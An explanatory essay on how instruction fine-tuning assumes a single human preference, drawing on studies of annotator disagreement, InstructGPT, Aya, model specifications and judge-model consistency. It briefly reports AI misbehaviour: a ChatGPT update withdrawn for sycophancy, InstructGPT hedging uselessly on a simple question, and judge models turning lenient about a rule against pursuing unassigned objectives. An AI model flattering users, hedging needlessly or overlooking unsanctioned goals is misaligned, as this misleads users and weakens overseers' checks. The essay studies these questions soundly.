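# The assumption of a single human preference in instruction fine-tuning

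## The assumption and the training method it concerns

In instruction fine-tuning, developers train a language model on instructions paired with written responses so that it does what people ask. The responses come from many people and, increasingly, from other models, and these writers differ in how they respond. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whose Instructions Count?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that the method nonetheless makes a single-target assumption, treating all the responses as if they reflected one consistent preference about how to respond. Whether the assumption holds, and whether it does any harm, depends on which part of the process one examines.

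### How a model learns to answer

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The pretrained model is good at continuing text, but it doesn't necessarily answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. It might also follow "Explain inflation" with "Explain unemployment", as an exam paper might.

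Instruction fine-tuning changes this behaviour by example. Someone, usually called an annotator or labeler, writes a response to an instruction, and the model learns to produce that response. The response is a demonstration. Suppose that three annotators each write one for "Explain inflation":

- Terse: "Inflation is a general rise in prices, which means that money buys less."
- Detailed: "Inflation is the rate at which prices in general go up. If a basket of groceries costs 100 dollars one year and 103 the next, inflation is 3 percent." Four more paragraphs follow, on how statisticians fill the basket, what pushes prices up and what central banks do about it.
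- Cautious: "Inflation usually means a general rise in prices, but economists disagree about its causes, and the official figure may not match what your own household pays."

All three are correct. For each token in a demonstration, the model receives the instruction and the preceding tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token the annotator wrote more probable. After "Inflation is", the terse demonstration raises the probability of "a" and the detailed one that of "the". The cautious one differs one word earlier, with "usually" after "Inflation". An ordinary training example does not record which annotator wrote it.

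Instruction fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining. Lambert explains that the data differ and that developers also mask the instruction, so the model receives it as input but gets no training signal for predicting it. The model therefore learns to write answers rather than questions.

A stage based on comparisons often follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early recipe, used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who supplied demonstrations for a training set of some 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to a prompt from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores any response, and used the scores to train the language model further. A demonstration provides one text to imitate,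 whereas a ranking only indicates which of several texts is better. Differences between annotators can affect both the demonstrations and the rankings. The annotator who wrote the terse explanation of inflation, for example, will probably also rank short answers above long ones.

Training recipes have since grown, though demonstrations still come near the beginning. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe that Lambert describes, starts with about a million instruction examples, most of them generated by other models. It then adds about a million comparisons and a round of training on problems whose answers a program can check.

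### What Zhang and colleagues claim

Zhang, Li and colleagues write that instruction fine-tuning implicitly assumes a "single, coherent 'ground-truth' preference" behind all human-written instructions. They observe that annotators prefer different styles, emphases and granularities. Granularity is how finely a response goes into its subject, so the terse explanation of inflation differs from the detailed one in granularity. The detailed and cautious explanations differ in emphasis, since the first focuses on measurement and the second on what remains in doubt. Style covers matters such as tone and layout. Zhang, Li and colleagues call the result preference bias, and argue that it can make a tuned model less robust and worse at generalising. Their method infers the dominant preference and adjusts the model's internal states towards it.

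The term "ground truth" was already used for simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, where researchers ask several annotators for a label and commonly keep the majority's. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace one formal version of the idea to Dawid and Skene in 1979. In that model, every item *i* has one hidden true label *z*ᵢ, and every annotator *j* has a personal pattern of errors *a*ⱼ. The label that annotator *j* gives to item *i* follows the probability *p*(*y*ᵢⱼ | *z*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ). All disagreement counts as unreliability, because an item cannot have two right labels. In instruction fine-tuning, *z*ᵢ would be the ideal explanation of inflation, and the three demonstrations would be imperfect attempts at it. Developers who fine-tune language models do not normally write down such an equation, so the claim depends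 heavily on the word "implicitly".

In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) extends this complaint to most work on aligning AI with human values, which in Sorensen's view rests on an unstated assumption that there is one target to align to.

"Human-written instructions" can refer to the prompts, the demonstrations, or the guidelines for annotators. In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's customers and the labelers wrote prompts, the labelers wrote demonstrations, and the researchers wrote the labeling instructions. In some datasets these categories overlap. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), for example, introduced a collection that reuses guidelines written for crowdworkers as instructions for the model.

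The argument depends on the demonstrations because, with the prompt masked from the loss, an annotator's preference for brevity can reach the model only through the text of the responses. Prompts can also carry preferences, but these are harmless. If one user writes "Explain inflation in one sentence" and another asks for an essay, the model can satisfy both because the difference is in its input. The problem arises when responses differ in ways the prompts do not account for. This can happen even without two demonstrations for the same prompt, since one annotator may answer "Explain inflation" in a line and another may answer "Explain interest rates" in a page, and the model learns from both. Guidelines matter indirectly, through their effect on what annotators write.

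### Three readings of the claim

The claim could be about how people collect the data, about the arithmetic of training, or about what people expect of the finished model.

On the collection reading, somebody imposes one target before training begins. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive annotation, where annotators apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, where they give their own. They asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Average agreement was 73.9 percent in the group that gave its personal view and 93.7 percent in the group with detailed guidelines. It was 72.5 percent in a control group that received only a short definition of hate speech, so producing a common answer took full guidelines, not just a request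 to apply a standard. Labeling a post is a much narrower task than explaining inflation, but detailed instructions serve the same purpose in both. Ouyang and colleagues wrote such instructions for their labelers and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that the model is therefore partly aligned to the researchers' own preferences. OpenAI has since published a specification of how its models should behave, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a "north star". That specification makes the single target a stated choice that people can criticize, rather than a hidden assumption.

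The loss reading, which puts the assumption in the training objective, is doubtful in its strict form. Instruction fine-tuning uses cross-entropy loss, which raises the probability of the words in the demonstrations, and a model can do well on it by dividing its probability among the terse, detailed and cautious answers. Sorensen likewise argues that in pretraining, which uses the same loss, the model learns a distribution over continuations rather than a single best one. The reading suits the later, reward-based stage better, because training for the highest score favours giving the top-scoring answer every time. Sorensen gives the example of models that nearly always pick 7 when asked for a random number. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning does have a related shortcoming, since the model has no input indicating whose preference applies.

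On the deployment reading, the assumption is that one model with one default behaviour suits every user. Few developers defend this when asked directly. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. In April 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default could not capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. It repeated the point that August in a report on a consultation with over 1,000 people, but added that defaults are still powerful. A developer can reject the assumption in principle and still ship a product in which most people meet the same default.

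Each reading can be true without the others. A bank that wants a terse assistant can use a strict style guide to get uniform demonstrations, even though its training loss would also have worked with varied ones, and it need not believe that terse answers suit anyone but its own customers. A start-up can collect demonstrations without guidelines, train on the varied results, and still offer everyone the same model. A developer could collect divergent rankings and train a separate model for each community, but use an objective that favours a single best answer for each model. Evidence for one reading is therefore not evidence for the others. For example, a finding that annotators disagree does not show that the loss reduces their preferences to a single one.

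### Why answers differ

Annotators who share a single target can still write different demonstrations, because of noise in the data or an unclear request. They share a target if they would converge on one answer once they all knew the relevant facts, understood the request in the same way, and had time to correct their mistakes. If each would still stand by a different answer, they have heterogeneous preferences.

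Errors fail this test, because an annotator who writes that inflation means a rise in the price of petrol has made a mistake and would presumably fix it. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) count labels as errors when annotators give them for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, a misread guideline or a fault in the interface, and recommend better training and clearer guidelines to prevent them. Plain inconsistency also fails the test, because someone who explains inflation briefly one day and at length the next, for no particular reason, has not shown two preferences. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25 percent of the time across four language tasks.

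Annotators may also disagree because a request is ambiguous, not because their preferences differ. "Explain inflation" could come from a student of economics or from a student of cosmology, where inflation is the rapid expansion of the early universe. Two annotators who guess differently may choose different responses even if they agree completely about how to answer each question. They have to guess because they seldom wrote the prompt themselves. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to infer the user's intention as best they could and to skip a prompt if it was very unclear. Ambiguity is evidence against the idea that every prompt has one right response. But each could still have one once the user has said what they mean, and one policy, such as asking which inflation the user has in mind, might satisfy everybody.

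Annotators can differ in taste even after the task is clarified. The terse annotator and the detailed one may know the same economics and picture the same reader, and still disagree about how much to say. This disagreement counts against the assumption that all the examples express one preference. It can still be fine to choose one style for a product, and doing so often does little harm, since a person who likes short answers rarely minds that somebody else gets long ones.

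Conflicts of value also remain, and they are harder to settle by choosing one answer. The annotator who wrote the cautious demonstration may believe that an assistant with millions of users should not present a contested account of what causes inflation as settled. Another annotator may find such hedging evasive and think the public deserves a straight answer. Both have views about what *other people* should receive, so neither giving each user their preferred version nor averaging the two resolves the disagreement.

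*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the NeurIPS paper, found all four causes in practice. It studied two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of responses, and sorted the disagreements into underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database, one model introduced itself as a database and another displayed a command prompt, both of which are fair interpretations. Of two responses on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Of two responses on acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one rejected the idea and the other listed some. The refusals category only roughly matches conflicts of value, since it includes disputes over whether a model was able to do a task. Still, over 75 percent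 of the disagreements involved something other than error. People who write from scratch have more room to differ than these annotators, who chose between finished texts, so the same causes very likely operate in demonstrations, though the proportions may not carry over.

It is difficult to tell these causes apart in a given case. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, called for theoretical work on what separates an error from a hard case, and two years later *VariErr NLI* (2024) reported that the field still had neither a theory nor a workable procedure. It collected annotators' reasons for their labels and had annotators check those reasons, including their own. A bare demonstration comes without reasons, so the cautious text on inflation could be the work of somebody who misread the guidelines, took the question for a request for investment advice, simply writes that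 way, or holds a principle about contested subjects. More text from the same person helps, but this requires a dataset that records who wrote what. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which trains models to imitate individual annotators, reports that annotator-specific behaviour is more reliable across a group of outputs than in a single one.

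## From many writers to one dataset

Before training, developers decide who will write the demonstrations, test applicants, give the writers guidelines, collect their responses and discard some of them. Some of these steps make the writers more alike, while others leave their differences in the data but remove the information that links each response to its writer. This distinction matters for the claim by Zhang and colleagues because a dataset in one consistent style fits the single-target assumption, but a dataset of varied responses without names only leaves the model unable to tell the writers apart.

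### Recruiting and screening

OpenAI recruited the contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Nineteen of the roughly 40 answered a survey about themselves. Of those who answered, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. Three quarters were under 35, and almost 90 percent had a university degree. The sample is small, but recruitment had clearly narrowed the range of writers before they received any instructions.

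Ouyang and colleagues also gave applicants a screening test, which they describe in an appendix. Applicants flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked responses by quality. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own and looked for about 75 percent agreement. Applicants also wrote demonstrations for sensitive prompts, and the researchers rated each demonstration from 1 to 7, looking for a score of about 6. The researchers applied both cutoffs loosely. Finally, applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

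The ranking test is the most relevant to style, because an applicant who reliably preferred one-line explanations would have lost marks whenever the researchers preferred longer ones, even if neither side had made a mistake. While that test favoured agreement about what was good, OpenAI used the question about cultural groups to broaden what its contractors could notice. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used the answers to assemble a team that could recognise offensive material in many communities.

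Screening does not seem to have made OpenAI's contractors agree more with one another. After screening and training, the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time when judging responses. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test. This group produced no training data, and its members agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time. Screening may have brought the contractors closer to the researchers, but these figures do not measure that.

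The Aya project, run by the research group Cohere For AI, recruited in nearly the opposite way. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that anyone fluent in a language could volunteer, with or without AI experience. In total, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered, and contributors produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and responses in 65 languages. This kept far more variety than OpenAI's process, but mostly between languages. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, the five most active contributors wrote everything, and one person wrote all the Zulu and another all the Sindhi. A model trained on the Zulu data therefore learns from a single writer, so the single-target assumption may be roughly true of that data, but only because nobody else volunteered.

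### What guidelines settle

Specific written guidelines remove differences more directly. OpenAI asked its contractors to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Its instructions for the final evaluation favoured clear language and discouraged long or rambling answers, which would help the terse annotator from the inflation example. For borderline cases in that evaluation, however, OpenAI told contractors to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The answer depends on personal taste, so the terse and detailed annotators could each honestly choose their own text.

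Ouyang and colleagues also revised the guidelines during the project as they found confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. Contractors were to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed every instruction would therefore have judged the training data and the finished model by different standards.

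A guideline can even create a preference that few of the writers started with. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned this from the contractors' rankings. The answer resembles the cautious explanation of inflation, so a developer who saw only the text could easily mistake the researchers' instruction for the writers' own preference.

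Aya's guidelines encouraged contributors to write examples that reflected their own language, culture, history and region, but were less permissive about length. Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a public quality score based on other contributors' ratings, and advised contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Responses became markedly longer afterwards. Contributors also edited existing examples, including each other's, and the edited responses were 25 percent longer on average. For examples that Aya's own contributors had written, the increase was 40 percent.

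Singh and colleagues found that reviewers tended to approve longer examples, but the correlation between length and approval was only 0.27, so reviewers must have approved plenty of short ones too. The one-sentence explanation of inflation would still have been an obvious candidate for expansion. A project can preserve a wide range of cultural knowledge and still train its model to favor long answers.

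### One response per prompt, without a name

The InstructGPT contractors still differed, but the dataset could not show it. Ouyang and colleagues report 14,378 prompts and 14,378 demonstrations, including those set aside for validation, which implies one demonstration per prompt. If the terse annotator received "Explain inflation", the dataset would contain one short answer and no sign that a colleague would have written a page. A reader could not tell whether the answer was short because the question called for a short answer or because that annotator wrote it.

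Each writer's preferences stay in the data, but nothing identifies them as one person's preferences. The rankings had a similar gap because, to limit costs, most comparisons were labeled by just one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting several labels per example could have shown where contractors disagreed, and therefore where a single model was unlikely to suit them all.

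An easier remedy is to record who wrote what, as Aya did. According to Cohere For AI's data card, every pair has an identifier for the person who submitted it, and a separate table holds demographic details. Anyone can therefore gather one contributor's responses and look for a consistent style. Developers tend to drop the identifier at the next step. The training library Oumi, for example, loads Aya by copying the prompt into a user's message and the response into an assistant's message, and leaves out everything else. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a single model whose training data included 199,500 of the pairs, in 64 languages. Another developer could keep Aya's identifiers by changing a few lines of code, but if nobody records the writer in the first place, no later method can recover that information with certainty.

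### Filtering

Most of InstructGPT's filters applied to prompts. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from each customer. None of these steps would have favoured one contractor's style over another's.

OpenAI also used a single scale of quality to choose among versions of the model trained to imitate the contractors' demonstrations. The researchers trained it for 16 passes, although after the first pass it became worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which would usually be a reason to stop. They continued because both the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving, and they chose the final version by its reward-model score. The rankings used to train the reward model therefore influenced even the model trained only on demonstrations.

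Aya's filters were mild. Singh and colleagues dropped languages with fewer than 50 contributions and kept an edited example only if the edits came to at least five characters. They also kept every original alongside its edited version, so the dataset includes 43,641 revisions of examples that Aya's own contributors had written. Where an editor lengthened a response, the model trains on both versions. A stricter filter that kept only the text reviewers preferred would have removed one of the few places in the data where two people's ideas of a good answer to the same question appear together.

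### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

OpenAI checked whether the finished model suited people who hadn't helped train it. The second group of contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the pretrained model it started from, at about the same rate as the first group. In another experiment, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by the groups they were trained on and 69.6 percent of choices by the group left out.

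These results suggest that the model did not merely memorise the quirks of 40 people, but they are much weaker evidence that one target suits everybody. GPT-3 was easy to beat because it often failed to answer the question at all, and annotators who prefer terse answers and those who prefer detailed ones would both choose a relevant answer over an irrelevant one. Having people choose between a short and a long answer from InstructGPT would have been a harder test. The second group also came from the same vendors as the first, and all five groups in the other experiment had passed the same screening. Ouyang and colleagues call the test preliminary and ask for more work on wider groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

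Ouyang and colleagues also say that the model serves the preferences of the contractors, themselves, and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined much of the training data. For most of the project, these customers came off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. They add that the contractors' choices were influenced by doing a paid job under instructions. They do not claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences. They say their aim was to show that the method can align a model to a particular reference group for a particular application. They doubt that the average preference is always the right one, and suggest that when a text affects a minority group, labelers who belong to that group could be given more weight.

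### When models write the demonstrations

Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (March 2023) shows how little human writing a dataset needs. It describes a model trained on 52,000 demonstrations, all generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which the team prompted with 175 human-written pairs as examples. Because almost all the text came from one source, the team did not need to screen writers for agreement or reconcile their styles.

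That source's answers could still vary. A model asked twice to explain inflation may write a sentence the first time and a page the second. But this variation does not reflect heterogeneous preferences, because the answers do not come from two people who each prefer their own. Whatever human preferences Alpaca learned had already passed through OpenAI's training process, and the Stanford team could not separate them again.

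By 2026 a large developer's process looks more like Alpaca's than InstructGPT's, although people still contribute to it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model with about 500 billion parameters. The company trained two specialised models, one for tasks such as programming and one for conversation and safety, and then merged them. An earlier version of Beam generated demonstrations for the first, and Reflection filtered these for correctness and quality. For the second, the company took opening messages from real users in a public collection of chatbot conversations. It then generated the rest of each conversation with a model and a simulated user, and used other models as judges to remove unsuitable material. Outside vendors supplied tasks with human-written scoring criteria. People also wrote some examples about the model's identity, but models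 generated most of the answers.

Selection can then have the same effect as screening did for InstructGPT. For questions about long documents, Reflection generated several answers to each prompt, scored them and kept the best. On open-ended questions, a judge model scored correctness, support in the documents and completeness. If the candidates were all accurate but one was terse, one detailed and one cautious, scoring for completeness would tend to favor the detailed one. The model never trains on the discarded answers, though many users might have liked them.

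Reflection uses human judgment again later, to calibrate the judge models that score Beam's conversations. Five annotators compare each pair of responses, and the company defines the "ground-truth" label as the mean of the three who agree most. Suppose that three annotators rate a response 4 out of 5 and two rate it 1. The mean of all five is 2.8, but the label is 4, and the two who disliked the response have no effect. This is sensible if they were careless, but if they belong to a minority who consistently want something else, the procedure excludes them by definition. The formula therefore makes the single-target assumption, though for comparisons rather than demonstrations.

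Reflection AI has some evidence that a single scale works. It asked annotators to rate nine attributes, such as coverage, focus and tone, and found that one factor, general quality, explained most of the pattern in the ratings and correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. The judge model also predicted that Beam would beat the rival model GLM-5.2 in 56.5 percent of comparisons, and human raters chose Beam in 56.3 percent. But people can each have a single overall sense of quality and still disagree about which responses are better. A judge that closely predicts the average may also be wrong about the same minority of people every time.

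The annotators' priorities also changed as Beam improved. At first they gave most weight to coverage, but later they cared less about it and more about focus. Partly for this reason, Reflection collected new ratings every two weeks. It also subtracted a penalty for length, because the scoring model gave long responses higher scores. The length of Beam's answer about inflation therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty Reflection set.

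### The specification as the target

A developer might reply to Zhang and colleagues that the choice is explicit, since the company decides how its model should behave, writes the decision down, and hires people or runs models to carry it out. On this view, an annotator who writes a one-line answer where the document calls for a full one has not expressed a rival preference that belongs in the data, just as a translator who dislikes the author's style is not entitled to change it. The developer would therefore see removing differences between annotators as quality control.

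Beam fits this description fairly well. Reflection ranks its principles in three tiers. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first, and nobody may override them. Accuracy and instruction-following come second, and helpful defaults come third. These defaults cover how comprehensive and efficient a response should be, and users can override them by asking for something else. A single specification can therefore allow for both brief responses to users who want brevity and thorough responses to those who don't. Annotators who prefer terse responses and those who prefer detailed ones would then disagree only about what to do when the user hasn't expressed a preference.

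The reply is strongest where the specification is public and therefore open to criticism, but public specifications are still rare. According to *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), only two official, up-to-date specifications are public: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The reply also fits some datasets badly. Aya's organisers asked contributors for their own perspectives, so they can't treat the resulting differences as failures to follow instructions.

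Even if a company has a specification, the reply works only if the document settles what annotators should write. The Model Spec contains instructions to be concise and conversational, to be thorough but efficient, and to express uncertainty. The terse, detailed and cautious annotators could each cite one of these to defend their explanation of inflation. They would need to know how to combine the instructions, which different readers may do differently.

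Liao and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, tested this with models as the readers. They took 57 rules from a simplified version of the Model Spec and 500 conversations, and asked six judge models whether each conversation broke the rules. Each judge considered every rule separately and also considered all 57 together. A "yes" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. Since breaking any one rule breaks the set, a consistent judge's verdict *Y* on the whole set *C* should equal its highest verdict on any single rule *c*ᵢ:

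*Y*(*C*) = max *Y*(*c*ᵢ)

Often it did not. In one conversation, a user asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. According to a Princeton blog summary by Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, the assistant called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without encouraging the parent to consult a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it considered only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given the full set of rules, which included that one.

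The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Part of this increase could come simply from checking more rules. If a judge wrongly flagged each rule 1 percent of the time, independently, then 57 checks would raise at least one false alarm in 44 percent of conversations. Comparing a judge's verdicts on a rule alone with its verdicts on the same rule in the full set avoids this problem. Between 65 and 79 percent of rules, depending on the judge, showed a statistically significant change, and the judge was almost always more lenient when the other rules were present. When judges had to list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict nearly always matched the list, so the change was in how they read the individual rules rather than in how they combined their verdicts.

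Some of the largest changes were in the rules about style. All six judges were more lenient about the rules on being concise and expressing uncertainty when they saw them alongside the others, and at least one judge was stricter about the rule on being thorough. A developer who used that judge to select demonstrations could therefore get a different balance of terse and detailed answers by changing how many rules the judge considered at once, even if the specification stayed the same.

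Leniency is sometimes right. If a rule to be concise is read alone, a long essay that the user asked for seems to violate it, but the other rules help explain why it should not count as a violation. Courts likewise read a statute as a whole. Liao and colleagues accept this, but they object that a judge model makes such trade-offs silently and may make them about rules that the developer meant to be absolute. For example, all six judges were less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing objectives that nobody had given the model. Developers who train with rules typically have each rule judged separately and combine the results, whereas a person who wants to know what the specification requires will probably read all of it, so the two may cite the same text with different targets in mind.

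The study is a limited test of the reply. It used a simplified document and mostly small or inexpensive judge models, and it did not train an assistant on the inconsistent verdicts to see whether its behaviour changed. It also did not include human annotators, though the 73 percent agreement among OpenAI's contractors suggests that people also apply shared instructions differently.

The problem can be reduced. Telling judges to go through the rules one at a time helped three of the six judges and made two worse. Further training cut one judge's inconsistency from 71 to 38 percent. That training moved the judge's verdicts on the full set towards its verdicts on single rules, but Liao and colleagues say moving the single-rule verdicts towards the full-set ones would have been equally valid, so somebody has to choose. They also had a model rewrite the rules to make them less ambiguous. The two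 best versions added explicit priorities and exemptions, and made about a fifth of the conversations consistent while making 4 percent inconsistent. The original rules had left those priorities to whoever applied them, so a developer who relied on the published text alone would have chosen only part of the target.

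## How much annotators differ, and why

Researchers usually measure disagreement by giving several people the same responses to judge. The simplest measure is the percentage of judgments that match, which OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. But two people who choose between a pair of responses at random will still agree about half the time. Kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

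Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. If two annotators agree on 75 percent of pairs and chance would give 50 percent, κ is 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large gaps between scores more heavily than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

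### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students in computer science judge 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset. Each item was a conversation with two possible responses. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response and indicated how much better it was. The same two students did both tasks for each item. The instructions left "quality" undefined so that the students could interpret it for themselves.

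Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons, which Dsouza and Kovatchev call moderate agreement. Developers tend to collect comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable than ratings, but these results don't show that they are.

The two tasks also produced disagreement about different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, as they were for about 10 percent of ratings and 13 percent of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.11 expected for unrelated sets of that size. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual item. Differences in strictness may be a simpler explanation for part of the mismatch. If a strict student rates two responses 1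 and 2 and a lenient one rates them 4 and 5, their ratings are three points apart, but both prefer the second response.

The students were not very consistent with themselves either. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the response each student's ratings favored with the same student's direct choice, and the two matched 60 percent of the time. Two students doing the same task agreed 54 percent of the time when rating responses and 59 percent when choosing between them. The difference is somewhat larger in kappa, which was 0.50 for students against themselves and about 0.40 for students against each other. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from inconsistency or from how the researchers put the question.

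### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used larger datasets and tried to identify the causes of disagreement. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

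They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can belong to several categories. The four causes in the last column are not part of the study's scheme, and some of the matches are approximate.

| Subject of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Ambiguity |
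| Length | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Taste or ambiguity |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Conflict of values |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% | Error or taste |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% | Conflict of values |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% | Conflict of values or taste |
| Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% | Error |

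Length is the most common subject in both datasets, so the terse and detailed explanations of inflation are typical. Complexity is harder to classify. One user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asked what it meant. One response brought in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other discussed only the apparent absurdity of the thought experiment. Annotators who chose differently may have different tastes, or they may have pictured readers with different backgrounds. In the second case, the user could resolve the disagreement by saying how much physics they knew.

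The mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts. Disagreements about safety and how to refuse are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from an Anthropic collection about harmful requests. The HelpSteer2 sample has none. The percentages are approximate. The researchers developed their categories on 100 disagreements from each dataset and checked them on another 50. They inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and agreed with each other on the causes with a kappa of just under 0.6.

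In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected many more opinions on each item, obtaining 25 independent judgments per item, or 31,250 in all. They used real chatbot queries with no single right answer. Annotators nearly all agreed on some pairs of responses and split widely on others. About 24 percent of the open-ended questions in the collection asked for an explanation of a concept, as "Explain inflation" would.

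### How many raters an item needs

Three or four opinions on an item can misrepresent how preferences are divided. Suppose that 60 percent of people would prefer the detailed explanation of inflation and 40 percent the terse one. If a developer asks three people at random, there is a 28 percent chance that all three will agree, which would hide the split, and a 35 percent chance that most of them will prefer the terse explanation. With five people, the chance of a majority for the terse explanation is still 32 percent.

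In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They built a simulator and fitted it to five real datasets, including one of toxic comments and one of chatbot conversations rated for safety. For each item, the simulator assigns a probability to every possible label. Simulated human raters and model A draw their labels from those probabilities, while model B draws from a noisier version. Model A is therefore better by construction, and the researchers looked for the fewest ratings a statistical test would need to detect the difference.

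For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than 10 raters per item. The right balance between items and raters depends on the measure. *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google by Korn and Welty (2026), advises collecting more items to match the majority's answer and more raters to capture the range of opinion. It says that the common practice of using one to five raters is often insufficient. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, by Homan, Korn and colleagues from the same group, says that relying on a single "gold standard" answer rests on an often hidden assumption, much as the NeurIPS paper says of instruction fine-tuning.

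Although these studies are about testing models rather than training them, they limit what one can conclude from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. With three to five annotators per pair, those datasets can show that disagreement is common overall, but they are much less reliable for identifying which pairs divide people. InstructGPT's data, with one contractor for most comparisons, can hardly show disagreement at all. A developer can still train a useful model without knowing exactly how opinion divides on every item.

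### Whether the differences are stable

If annotators disagreed only because of random slips, a person's judgment of one item would not help predict their judgment of the next. *Forest vs Tree* makes this simplification by treating ratings as independent draws. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* and tracked each rater across items.

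One study used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings and majority-vote accuracy as the measure, the *p*-value for distinguishing the better model from the worse one was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it took this into account. A higher *p*-value means weaker evidence, and 0.05 is the usual limit. The evidence weakens because one person's ratings are not independent. Someone who is strict about one conversation tends to be strict about the next, so 20 ratings from one person carry less information than one rating each from 20 people. The result is consistent with people bringing lasting standards to the task, but it does not show what those standards are.

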